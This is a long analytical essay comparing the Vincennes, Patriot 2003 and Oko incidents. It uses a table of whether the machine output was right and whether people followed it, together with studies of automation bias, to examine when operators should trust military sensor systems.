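# When to trust the machine in military incidents: the Vincennes, Patriot and Oko cases compared

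## The four combinations of machine and human judgement

Air-defence and missile-warning systems use computers to process radar or satellite data and present the results to people, who must decide whether to act on them. Military engineers and psychologists who study automation have long debated how far those people should trust the results. Much of the debate rests on a handful of incidents. Three of the best documented, from 1983, 1988 and 2003, each involved a different relation between machine and human judgement.

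On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the southern Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, took off from the joint military and civilian airfield at Bandar Abbas. Members of the crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. The ship's combat system, Aegis, recorded it climbing throughout, according to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). About seven minutes after the ship first detected the aircraft, the captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire. Two missiles hit it, and Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reports that all 290 people on board died.

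Patriot is the US Army's ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles. Late on 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* attributes the loss to the Tornado being misidentified as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters. On 2 April, Patriot fire destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

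Oko was the Soviet satellite network for detecting missile launches from the United States. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, it signalled one launch, and then four more, to a command centre south of Moscow. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported that the alarm was false, although he had no proof, and no missiles came.

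### What each system gives its operators

Aegis and Patriot computers group radar echoes that seem to come from the same object into a track, which is a running record of the object's position, speed, altitude and any identity that the computer or the crew has assigned to it. Flight 655 was track number 4131. Both systems can also help identify an aircraft by sending an IFF ("identification friend or foe") query, a radio signal that a working transponder answers with a code. A missing answer proves little because, as the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* points out, the transponder may have broken or someone may have switched it off by accident.

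The three systems differ in what the computer does with a track. In 1988 Aegis measured the track and displayed it, and the crew worked out what type of aircraft it was. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the investigation that the Navy had "never advertised" Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. Patriot also classifies the track by the kind of object it is. MIT Technology Review describes the operators' screen as icons that stand for the computers' conclusions. Oko's satellites looked for the infrared glow of rocket exhaust, and a computer on the ground raised the alert when it classified a signal as a launch.

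Aegis and Patriot can also fire without anyone pressing a button. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) finds that the two systems have closely matched modes, from manual identification up to automatic engagement, in which the system fires at threats that meet set conditions unless a human stops it. The official reports on 2003 describe the battery that hit the Tornado as in "autonomous operation", but this term does not refer to automatic engagement. It means only that the battery was working without full links to its headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, and it reached headquarters by radio through another battery.

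Any such system can make two kinds of error. A false alarm identifies a harmless object as a threat, and a miss fails to identify a real threat. With a given sensor, a setting that produces fewer of one produces more of the other. Patriot and Oko both gave false alarms, and on the Vincennes the crew produced one. None of the three incidents was a miss, which limits what they can teach, because fear of a miss was present in all of them. An Iraqi jet had struck the American frigate USS Stark the year before the Vincennes incident, and the investigation lists that attack among the captain's reasons for firing.

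### The table

The machine's output may be right or wrong, and the people may follow it or depart from it. They follow it when they act in line with it, and depart from it when they act against it, either knowingly or because they misread it.

| | People follow the output | People depart from it |
|---|---|---|
| **Output right** | Ordinary success | Vincennes, 1988 |
| **Output wrong** | Patriot, 2003 | Oko, 1983 |

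The top left corner holds no famous incident because successes don't prompt inquiries, but it is not empty. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) counts eleven engagements by American Patriot units in the 2003 campaign. Nine were successful engagements of ballistic missiles, and the other two were the shootdowns of the Tornado and the F/A-18. Those two led an Army general to commission a study from John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory. The bottom right corner is probably missing cases too, because when a crew doubts a wrong classification and holds fire, the aircraft flies home and there may be nothing to report. Petrov's decision became public only in the 1990s.

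We cannot tell from these incidents how often each combination occurs, because they were selected for ending in disaster or coming close to it. To count one machine failure against one human failure and conclude that the two are equally reliable would leave out most of the cases.

### Misuse and disuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley set out terms for the two combinations in which people go wrong. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse of automation, which they say is commonly caused by false alarms. A third term, abuse, covers designers and managers who automate a task without regard for the effect on the people left in charge. The table leaves out abuse because it records only what the operators did on the day. This omission matters particularly for the Patriot cases. Hawley warns against blaming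 the crews too much, and Ivor Caplin, a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame for the loss of the Tornado and listed several contributory factors (Caplin, 2004).

The usual explanation for misuse is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. This bias produces errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong output, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Both belong in the bottom left corner, since a person who relies on the absence of a warning is also following the machine. The Patriot shootdowns were errors of commission.

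*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, measured both kinds of error. Eighty students watched gauges and reported waypoints on simulated flights, and half had an automated aid that prompted them. On six of 100 events the aid failed to give a prompt. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, against 0.18 for students without it. On six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction, and the students obeyed it 3.92 times on average, although the experimenters had told them that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not. They also underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. The students with the aid still did better over all 100 events, with about 89 correct responses against 84, because they did better when the aid was right.

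An Army Research Laboratory experiment measured how often people went along with a machine that was wrong and how often they rejected one that was right. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes students who looked at some 200 photographs of terrain for three-quarters of a second each, saw a computer's verdict on whether a camouflaged soldier was in the picture, and then gave their own. Depending on the group, the computer was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. The students' error rate was 0.27 when the computer was wrong and 0.13 when it was right. Because there were only two possible answers, every error meant either agreeing with a wrong verdict (misuse) or rejecting a correct one (disuse). The report concludes that people were more prone to misuse.

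That conclusion needs some care, because one rate applies only to the pictures the computer got wrong and the other only to those it got right. If the rates held for a computer that was right on 900 pictures out of 1,000, the students would make 27 errors by agreeing with it and 117 by disagreeing. If it was right on only 600, they would make 108 and 78. Which failure is more common therefore depends on the computer's accuracy, even if people's habits stay the same. It is also possible that a well-hidden soldier fooled the student and the computer separately, in which case their agreement does not show that the student relied on the computer.

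It also mattered when the students saw the computer's answers. In related experiments, they saw each one only after committing to their own, and later chose whether their reward would depend on their own answers or the computer's. Of those who had learned that the computer was far more accurate than they were, 81% still chose their own.

Dzindolet and colleagues also offer a stricter definition, on which misuse means relying on an aid when ignoring it would bring the better result, and disuse means ignoring an aid when relying on it would. They present this as a matter of what a rational decision maker would do, which can differ from what turned out best in a single case. An operator who follows a machine that is nearly always right has not necessarily misused it when its output turns out to be wrong. Because the table sorts cases by outcome, it cannot settle whether the Patriot crews were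 wrong to trust their system or Petrov was right to doubt his. That depends on what they could have known at the time.

### Data, classification, alert and recommendation

"Output" in the table covers four things. Data are measurements, such as an altitude. A classification is a judgement of what the object is. An alert is a warning that something dangerous is happening, and a recommendation is a proposed action, such as firing. Aegis supplied data, Patriot a classification and Oko an alert, so "right" and "followed" mean something different in each case.

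The Vincennes belongs in the top right corner only because its crew contradicted the correct altitude on their own consoles. It is much less certain that the correct altitude would have saved the airliner, because the crew still had to interpret it. Crowe observed that the airliner's height fitted an attacker as well as a commercial flight, and he doubted that the false reports of a descent had decided the outcome. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, leaned the other way and thought that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied on the system's data alone.

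Calling the machine "right" in the Vincennes case needs a qualification. A separate indicator on the ship showed a military IFF code, which an operator attached to Flight 655. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* traces the signal to a plane on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, but it only held data from which a reader might have inferred that. The only aircraft type anyone entered for the track was F-14, a label that a crew member put on the ship's large display.

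A classification leaves less room for interpretation. Once Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile, the battery's self-defence rules allowed it to fire, so accepting the classification was close to deciding to shoot. With the F/A-18, the system also recommended firing. Brookings cites a Center for Naval Analyses finding that the operator approved the recommendation without independently scrutinising the available information.

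Petrov had no missiles to launch, so following the Oko alert would have meant reporting it to his superiors as genuine. That report would have been one step towards a decision by the Soviet leadership, and nobody can say how likely the remaining steps were. He also departed from the machine in a different way from the Vincennes crew. Petrov knew what the system indicated and rejected it, which is an override. The man on the Vincennes who called out a falling altitude believed he was reporting what the system showed, so the crew did not override anything.

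### Opposite lessons from the same incidents

How much authority people think a machine should have tends to depend on which of these cases they start with. In 1988 the leaked findings on the Vincennes cleared the equipment, and Time blamed sailors who had misread good data under pressure. That account makes it easy to conclude that the human is the weak part. After 2003 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, wanted Patriot to move towards a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy, with more operator control over engagements. Petrov's decision became a standard argument for having a person judge a warning before any weapon is launched. Kahn and colleagues, who compare the Vincennes with Patriot, conclude that a human in the loop cannot prevent all accidents.

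Each of these lessons fits its own incident but fails on another. Under a rule of always acting on the machine's output, the Vincennes crew might have spared Flight 655, but Patriot crews would still have shot down the Tornado and the F/A-18, and Moscow would have received a report of five incoming missiles. Leaving the judgement to people would have changed nothing on the Vincennes, where people were already making it.

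## Accurate data, wrong reading: USS Vincennes in 1988

The crew members who misread the data worked in the ship's combat information centre, a dark room full of consoles and large screens. They had been firing at Iranian gunboats for about four minutes when Flight 655 took off, and during the fight the ship crossed into Iranian waters. The ship's computers recorded throughout, and Rear Admiral Fogarty's team sent the tapes to a naval laboratory in Virginia. The laboratory recovered the aircraft's position, height and speed second by second, along with most operators' button presses.

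The laboratory could not recover any record of what Rogers and his two senior advisers did at their own consoles. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992), a master's thesis by Dotterway that draws on interviews with Rogers, notes that nobody recorded the internal voice circuit either. Most of the crew's account therefore comes from memory, except for the radio warnings to the aircraft, which the Vincennes taped. Memories were unreliable even on ships that were not fighting. An officer on the frigate USS Sides recalled the aircraft at about 10,000 feet as it left Bandar Abbas, when the tapes showed it at 2,500.

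### The seven minutes

The table compares the tapes with the crew's account, using the timeline in the US Department of Defense investigation. Times are in Iranian time and distances are in nautical miles. Both civil and military aircraft give Mode III IFF replies, but only military aircraft give Mode II replies.

| Time | Distance | What the tapes recorded | What the crew said or later remembered |
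|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles | 900 feet; Mode III, code 6760 | Mode III, code 6675 |
| 10:20 | 34 miles | 6,160 feet; Mode III only | Mode II, code 1100; "F-14" |
| 10:21 | 29 miles | 7,000 feet | Radio warnings giving 7,000 feet |
| 10:22 | 25 to 20 miles | 8,400 feet, rising to about 10,000 | Radio warnings giving 9,000 and 10,000 feet; one operator remembered 12,000 feet, then a descent |
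| 10:23 | 15 miles | 11,000 feet | One operator remembered 11,000 feet, two others 7,700 and 7,800 |
| 10:24 | 12 to 10 miles | 12,370 feet, rising to 12,950; up to 385 knots | 7,800 feet and descending; 445 knots |
| 10:24:43 | 8 miles | 13,500 feet when the first missile hit | About 7,000 feet |

An operator labelled the new track "unknown assumed enemy", as a standing order required for anything coming from Iran. The identification supervisor looked through the airline timetable at his console and found no match. Flight 655 was listed for 9:50 but had left 27 minutes late. The Naval History and Heritage Command also blames the darkness of the room and a change of time zone between Bandar Abbas and Dubai.

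At about 10:20 the supervisor announced a Mode II reply with code 1100, which the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. Flight 655 cannot have sent it, since Airbus had never delivered an airliner with Mode II equipment. The supervisor had read the code on a remote control indicator, which shows IFF replies without necessarily tying them to a track. The display picks up replies from a chosen distance, called the range gate. The gate does not follow a selected aircraft as it moves, so the operator has to adjust it by hand. The supervisor selected Flight 655 as it left the airfield and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The airliner flew towards the ship while the gate stayed near Bandar Abbas, where military aircraft were parked. A query from the Vincennes could have triggered one of their transponders.

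A reply from the ground at that range would not normally reach a ship, but that morning a layer of air near the surface was trapping radio waves and carrying them much further than usual, an effect called ducting. Fogarty thought the signal could have come from an F-14, an F-4 or a C-130 transport. The Naval History and Heritage Command thinks an F-14 is most likely. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command and reviewed the findings, called the explanation plausible but noted that nobody could verify the source. Two other operators testified that they had seen the Mode II code, yet the main system never held one for this track. Another crew member queried the aircraft again after the supervisor's report and got only Mode III. That reply might have raised a doubt but could not settle the matter, because Iranian military aircraft also answered in Mode III.

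Someone may have said "F-14" before the supervisor did. Several people believed they had heard it from the ship's signals intelligence room. The operator there denied saying it, but Fogarty concluded that the room probably had raised the alert. A crew member typed the label onto the large display. Rogers' air-warfare adviser then radioed the task force commander that an F-14 was closing and that the ship meant to fire at 20 miles. The commander, who had no usable live data to check the report against, agreed on the condition that the ship warn the aircraft first. One officer who had watched the track climb jumped up and called out that it was possibly a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard.

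The warnings had begun at 10:19, and the aircraft answered none of them. Some went out on a military frequency, and some of those addressed an "Iranian fighter" or an "Iranian F-14". The others went out on the international distress frequency and addressed an "unidentified" or "unknown" aircraft. The pilot was busy with the climb and with air traffic control, and Fogarty thought he was probably not listening to the distress frequency. If he was, he had little reason to think that the calls were meant for him. American crews in the Gulf also had almost no experience of how airliners responded to such calls. Of 150 challenges they issued in the month before, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners.

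The taped warnings are also the best evidence of what the crew knew. They gave the aircraft's altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. Until the aircraft was about 20 miles away, people in the room were reading its correct altitude from their consoles and broadcasting it.

Rogers did not fire at 20 miles because the aircraft was emitting none of the radar signals he would have expected from a fighter. Fogarty found that the altitudes reaching Rogers stayed correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, at roughly 10:23:45. After that, the tactical information coordinator, who helped to manage the air picture, reported that it was descending. The coordinator updated his superiors at every gap in the voice circuit and ended up shouting. The air-warfare adviser passed the reports on to Rogers without looking at the readout on his own console.

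Rogers turned the firing key at 10:24:05. According to the tapes, one operator had by then pressed the button asking for a missile-guidance radar more than twenty times, because the officer who had to authorise it had not completed the steps. That officer kept pressing "engage" while the system was prompting him to select a weapon. Two missiles left the ship 17 seconds after the key turned, and the first hit 21 seconds later. Rogers had known of a possible threat for about four minutes, but Crist estimated that he had less than one minute to decide.

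### Why the crew reported a descent

The crew held to this version on the evening of the shootdown, when they reported in a message that the aircraft had been at 7,800 feet, descending, at 445 knots (about 512 miles an hour). Admiral Crowe's first public account was similar. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he said the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles an hour, at a height of 7,000 to 9,000 feet. The highest speed on the tapes before the missiles hit was 385 knots (about 443 miles an hour).

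The mismatch puzzled Fogarty enough that he called in a psychiatrist and a physiologist from the Navy. They attributed it to "scenario fulfillment", the unconscious distortion of incoming information to fit a situation a person already believes in. Someone convinced that a fighter is attacking may see or remember a descent because he expects an attacker to descend. On this account, the coordinator accepted the Mode II report, took the aircraft for an F-14 from then on, and unconsciously distorted later readings to fit that belief. He also thought the officer running the anti-air team was weak and stepped in to compensate, so his reports carried unusual weight.

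One detail in the timeline fits this theory well, though the investigators did not use it. The air-warfare adviser remembered that after Rogers ordered the crew to aim a missile-guidance radar at the aircraft, it veered towards another American ship. The tapes show that no such radar was assigned to the track until after Rogers had turned the firing key, and that the aircraft's course changed by only about five degrees in the last four minutes. The adviser seems to have remembered a hostile reaction to a radar that the Vincennes had not yet aimed at the aircraft.

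Fogarty also allowed for a simpler mistake. The coordinator may have called out only the distance, which others took for altitude, or he may have swapped the two numbers on his readout. At about 10:24 the aircraft was 12 miles away at just over 12,000 feet, so its distance in miles and its altitude in thousands of feet were almost the same number, though the distance was falling and the altitude rising. The coordinator later testified that the aircraft was at 10,000 feet and 10 miles away when the ship fired its missiles.

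The Naval History and Heritage Command gives a different explanation, and presents it as fact. Warships share tracks over a data link, and each track carries a four-digit number. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474. USS Sides reported the same aircraft as 4131, and Aegis matched the two, adopted 4131 and released 4474 for reuse. Rogers later asked about 4474 and was told it was descending at 450 knots. That was true of an American jet over the Gulf of Oman, which by then had that number. In the version Rogers gave Dotterway, the jet was an A-6 attack aircraft, and an operator typed in the old number instead of selecting the airliner's symbol on the screen. Aegis did not alert anyone when it changed a track's number.

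The tapes support part of this. At 10:22 someone at one console called up track 4474 for five seconds. The track was an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Two crew members remembered the supposed F-14 flying at 445 and 450 knots, speeds that the airliner never reached before the missiles hit it. No one has offered a better explanation for those figures than that they came from track 4474. The published report contains no recollection from the person at that console.

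Some of the evidence counts against this explanation. The readout for 4474 would have shown distance and bearing as well as speed, and 110 miles to the south-east is hard to mistake for 20 miles to the north. A British warship had also reported the track as a friendly strike aircraft. The timing fits poorly too. Rogers placed his question at the 20-mile point, but Fogarty found that the altitudes reported to him were correct for another five miles. Track 4474 dropped out of the Vincennes's system about forty seconds after the operator looked at it, so it had probably gone by the time Fogarty dates the first false report to Rogers. The timeline also gives the jet's altitude only once, which does not establish that it was descending. Fogarty ruled out a "crossover" on the data link, but he meant two aircraft sharing the number 4131, so his finding does not rule out the reuse of 4474 as an explanation.

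To try to settle the question, Dotterway collected 18 altitudes that crew members remembered. She removed those within 2,000 feet of the altitudes on the tapes, along with two that fitted no pattern. The remaining nine fell steadily with time, with a correlation of −0.84. She concluded that people had been watching a second aircraft, and that stress mattered less than Fogarty thought. The method is too weak to support these conclusions, because removing the memories that matched a climbing aircraft is bound to leave the ones that did not. Most of the fall in the remaining figures also depends on one operator, who remembered 12,000 feet at 10:22. The other eight figures all lie between 5,500 and 7,800 feet and come from the last minute or two.

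Some of those figures may come from after the missiles hit. Fogarty's team noticed that the 7,800 feet reported by one operator, and by several others, matched the height of the falling wreckage 33 seconds after impact. If they saw the number then and later recalled seeing it earlier, that would explain the figure, but not a descent reported before Rogers fired.

The coordinator may have confused distance with height, while someone else read the wrong track and others remembered the falling wreckage. No source demonstrates this combination of errors, and Crowe wrote that the investigation had failed to reconcile the reports with the data. Three other crew members backed the coordinator, but Crowe doubted that they had all reached their view independently. Without a recording of the voice circuit, nobody can establish who first reported a descent, or exactly when Rogers heard it.

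### Was the machine right?

Fogarty concluded that Aegis "functioned as designed", and Crowe agreed that its data were accurate. The evidence supports them on height, speed and position. Witnesses on USS Sides confirmed the climb and the Mode III reply. But a system can work as designed and still leave its operators with a false picture, and the label "machine right" is too strong in three respects.

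The IFF reading is the clearest of these. The signal was apparently genuine, and the error was assigning it to Flight 655. The investigation attributes that error to the supervisor, but the equipment let him select one aircraft while the IFF gate, the area from which it accepted replies, stayed where that aircraft had been. Fogarty asked the Navy to look for a way to make the gate follow the selected track. If the reading counts as machine output, the crew followed one misleading output and went against several accurate ones, and the Vincennes belongs partly in the bottom left cell of the table of four combinations.

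The displays are a second problem. The large screens could show a track's course, speed and typed label, but not its current altitude. For that, an operator had to select the track and read a number on the small screen at his console. The readout gave no rate of climb, so he had to read the number twice and compare to tell whether the aircraft was rising. The incorrect label "F-14", which a person had typed, was on a large screen and so was easier to see than the correct altitude from the radar. Rogers did not normally use the small readout because he thought his operators were better trained to read it. His own large screen was set to the gunboats.

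Aegis did not identify types of aircraft, and its radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. The mistaken claim that it identified Flight 655 as civilian may come from the habit of calling Mode III the civilian code, as the Naval History and Heritage Command does. Fogarty considered Mode III the least reliable of the IFF replies for deciding whether to fire, because any aircraft can send it, and Iranian military aircraft also sometimes followed the airline routes. The Aegis data showed a Mode III reply, a steady climb and a position inside a 20-mile-wide airway, which together made an airliner likely.

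So the machine was right about where the aircraft was and what it was doing. On what the aircraft was, it gave no answer.

### Whether the altitude decided the matter

Crowe and Crist both concluded that Rogers had acted properly on what he was told, but they disagreed about how much the false altitude had contributed. Crowe doubted that it had settled the issue, partly because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked the ship. Rogers had also testified that the descent was one piece of information among many. The other grounds for suspicion would have remained: the aircraft had come from an airfield the military used, it was heading for the ship, and it was not answering. Crowe also doubted that the F-14 label had settled the issue. Without it, he thought, the track would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it in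 the same way.

Crist thought the last report, of an aircraft descending rapidly towards the ship, "may have been pivotal". He severely criticised the air-warfare adviser, an experienced officer, for relying on one or two petty officers when a glance at his console would have shown him they were wrong. Crist also reported an administrative censure of an officer whose name is blacked out in the released copies. Crowe recommended cancelling the censure, and the Secretary of Defense, Frank Carlucci, ordered it withdrawn, according to the US Department of Defense papers.

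Rogers' own conduct gives Crist some support. At 20 miles he had the F-14 report, the aircraft's silence and his commander's permission to fire, but he held back. By ten miles he had also heard that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. Fogarty, too, listed altitude among the most useful signs that an aircraft meant no harm. But the distance had halved in the same period, and Rogers believed he could not let the aircraft come much closer. The false reports arrived just as he was running out of time to decide, so the effects of the two cannot be separated. A correct altitude would have given Rogers a reason to doubt that he was under attack, but it is uncertain whether he would have acted on it with less than a minute left.

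### The same aircraft seen from USS Sides

Commander David Carlson, the captain of USS Sides, was tracking the same aircraft from about 18 miles away from the Vincennes, and he too heard the cruiser call it an F-14. He ordered radio warnings and then had his missile radar aimed at the aircraft, since a fighter would probably have detected the beam and reacted. The aircraft did not react. His own radar showed it climbing gradually, and his crew picked up no signals typical of an F-14. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he concluded that it was an airliner.

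His evidence to the US Department of Defense investigation was more guarded. He recalled judging the aircraft to be no threat, partly because of how it would pass his ship and partly because of an F-14's limited ability to attack ships. The second reason would apply even if the aircraft had been a fighter. But two of his crew remembered identifying it as the regular flight that sailors called the "Haj" and telling the watch officer, who did not recall hearing them.

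The comparison shows that people could reach the right answer from the aircraft's climb, its Mode III reply and the absence of fighter signals, without a machine to name the aircraft type. It is not a fair test of the two crews, because Sides was not in a gun battle and did not have the aircraft flying straight at it.

Carlson did not pass his judgement on to the Vincennes. He assumed that a ship with Aegis had a better picture than he did.

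## Wrong classification, trusted: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Unlike Carlson, who deferred to another ship's equipment on his own initiative, Patriot crews learned to defer to theirs in training. According to the Ministry of Defence, instructors taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Crews with that training killed three allied airmen in the spring of 2003.

Two soldiers at radar screens in a van control a Patriot battery. They answer to a battalion command centre, which normally sends them a wider picture of the airspace over a data link. The Defense Science Board (2005) notes that Patriot's job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, and that batteries could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles but had no assigned role against aircraft. In both shootdowns, the crew saw the symbol for a missile and believed they were firing at an attacking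 missile rather than any aircraft.

### The Tornado, 22 March

Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. Ground staff had tested its encrypted IFF, called Mode 4, before engine start, and the crew checked the IFF switches again when they re-entered Kuwaiti airspace. The missile hit at 02:48 local time on 23 March, when the aircraft was at 17,938 feet and had just begun to descend.

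The battery had been watching for ballistic missiles. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) describes the Tornado's approach as a combat landing, in which the pilot stays high until close to the airfield and then dives. As the dive began, the flight path met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the battery's crew saw the symbol for one coming straight at them. They received no reply to an IFF query and fired.

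The RAF board of inquiry named eight contributory factors. Five concerned Patriot, one concerned the Tornado's transponder, and two concerned airspace planning and the instructions to aircrew.

The first problem was the classification criteria, which were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. McCarthy argues that the battalion could have asked for this by radio and the crew could have typed in the narrower values by hand. Few crews would probably have thought of it. Douglas's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an Army information paper, lists soldiers' "minimal" knowledge of Patriot's start-up settings, and of how they affect the air battle, among the campaign's problems.

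The label "machine wrong" is slightly misleading for the Tornado, because the computer correctly applied criteria that people had chosen and that were wrong for Kuwait. It was tracking a real object, and nobody has suggested that it measured the aircraft's path badly.

The cause of the IFF failure is less certain. The board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had responded to any query during the mission, yet a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had logged no fault. The most likely explanation was a power failure of a kind that might not trigger a cockpit warning. The battery had also not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted IFF mode that coalition aircraft used, and the board counted this as a further cause. But the codes would have made no difference if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder.

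The missing IFF reply was also weaker evidence than it may have seemed to the crew. Patriot's computer uses the lack of a reply as one of its signs of a hostile missile, and the board found that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the classification altogether. The track's silence therefore could not independently confirm the classification, which already depended on it.

Headquarters would have given a better second opinion. The board thought that a crew with the wider air picture would probably have recognised a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. This crew was working alone, with only a voice relay through a neighbouring battery, and McCarthy doubts that anyone could have got an answer through it in time. In a briefing on the war's lessons, the Army urged that "every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units". In the official reports, an autonomous unit is a battery working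 alone, though Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) presents this as advice against leaving Patriot on automatic.

Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The British figure is about one minute, while Hawley gives less than ten seconds without saying when he starts counting. The difference matters because the board found that if the crew had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A crew with a minute could have spent part of it watching the track, but a crew with ten seconds could have done very little. The board did not say how long a delay would have been needed, and if the missile had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting would have risked the crew's radar and possibly their lives. But the doctrine of engaging early gave up whatever time there was to wait, and waiting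 was the only check that didn't require a working transponder or a radio.

The aircraft's crew had no reason to do anything differently. They followed the published speeds and heights for the approach, which did not take the Patriot batteries' positions into account. There was a procedure for aircraft with a failed IFF, but a crew could use it only if they knew theirs had failed.

US Central Command officials blamed the misidentification on the Tornado's transponder, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), and found that the Patriot crew had fired within the rules and without negligence. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed the rules among the causes because they were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft from this sequence of events.

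Accounts also differ on whether the crew or the system fired the missile. According to the British summary, the crew launched it, but Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity* reports that Patriot batteries were in automatic engagement mode at the time. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, implies that automatic engagement was normal practice, but also mentions an automatic mode specifically for ballistic missiles. Perhaps a battery engaged ballistic missiles automatically while its crew fired manually at anything else, which would reconcile the accounts. The British version is safer to rely on because the inquiry had the witness statements.

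### The F-16 and the battery, 24 March

Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reports that two days later an American F-16 attacked a Patriot battery about 30 miles south of Najaf after the battery's radar had locked on to it. According to the Defense Science Board, the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile system. The attack damaged the radar but hurt nobody. Government Executive reports that the crew had left the system on automatic while they took cover, and that the radar had identified the jet as hostile.

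The F-16 attacked with an AGM-88, an anti-radiation missile. Patriot's self-defence rules existed for this kind of attack, but this one came from an American aircraft.

### The F/A-18, 2 April

Just after midnight on 2 April, two F/A-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq, returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. One Patriot battery mistook Lieutenant Nathan White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion command centre, which designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery, nearer the front, also detected the jet and concluded that the battery and the unit it was defending were the targets. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that these reports left everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". Two Patriot missiles then destroyed the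 jet.

That confidence would have been reasonable if the reports had been independent. But two radars of the same type, running similar software in the same electronic surroundings, are likely to make the same mistake. Agreement between them helps to rule out a fault in one set but does much less to rule out a fault they share.

#### Where the false track came from

Central Command's summary did not explain how an aircraft came to look like a much faster missile. In 2007 Hawley described the jet as misclassified, like the Tornado, but in 2017 Hawley wrote that electromagnetic interference had produced a track with no missile behind it. In this account, the battery fired at the track with one of the newer Patriot interceptors, which turn on their own seekers as they approach the target. With no missile to find, the seeker picked up the F/A-18 instead. The Army's own history of the campaign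 offers some support for this later account. Electronic signals on the crowded battlefield interfered with each other, which could have contributed to the loss, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*.

In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a critic of Patriot since the 1991 Gulf War, suggests how such a track might arise. He imagines two Patriot radars in the same operating mode tracking one aircraft. A pulse from the second radar bounces off the aircraft and reaches the first radar slightly later than the first radar's own echo. A radar works out distance from the time an echo takes to return, so the late pulse looks like an echo from something further away. In Postol's example, the delay is a tenth of a millisecond. Light travels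 30 kilometres in that time, but this covers the journey out and back, so the "ghost" appears about 15 kilometres beyond the aircraft. Because the radar is looking upwards, the ghost also appears higher. For some altitudes and some spacings between radars, its apparent height, speed and rate of descent closely match those of a short-range ballistic missile.

This would fit both of Hawley's accounts, since the track would be false but a real aircraft would have caused it. It remains a guess, as Postol acknowledges in his title. The radar recordings that might have confirmed or refuted it probably do not exist, since *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) reports that none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

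If interference is the right explanation, the two shootdowns involved different kinds of machine error. The system misclassified the Tornado from sound data, but its data on the F/A-18 were themselves wrong, so a crew that checked the track rather than relying on the classification would still have seen partly false information.

#### The order and the engagement mode

The Army had changed its practice after the Tornado shootdown. Commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so, according to Hawley, they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The system stayed in automatic engagement and kept tracking and selecting targets, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

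On 2 April the tactical director in the command centre ordered "Bring your launchers to ready". He wanted the batteries prepared to fire, but they were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become available engaged the track. Hawley thinks the director either did not know about the mode or forgot it under pressure. Riggs, citing anonymous Army sources, also reports that the order set off the automatic sequence.

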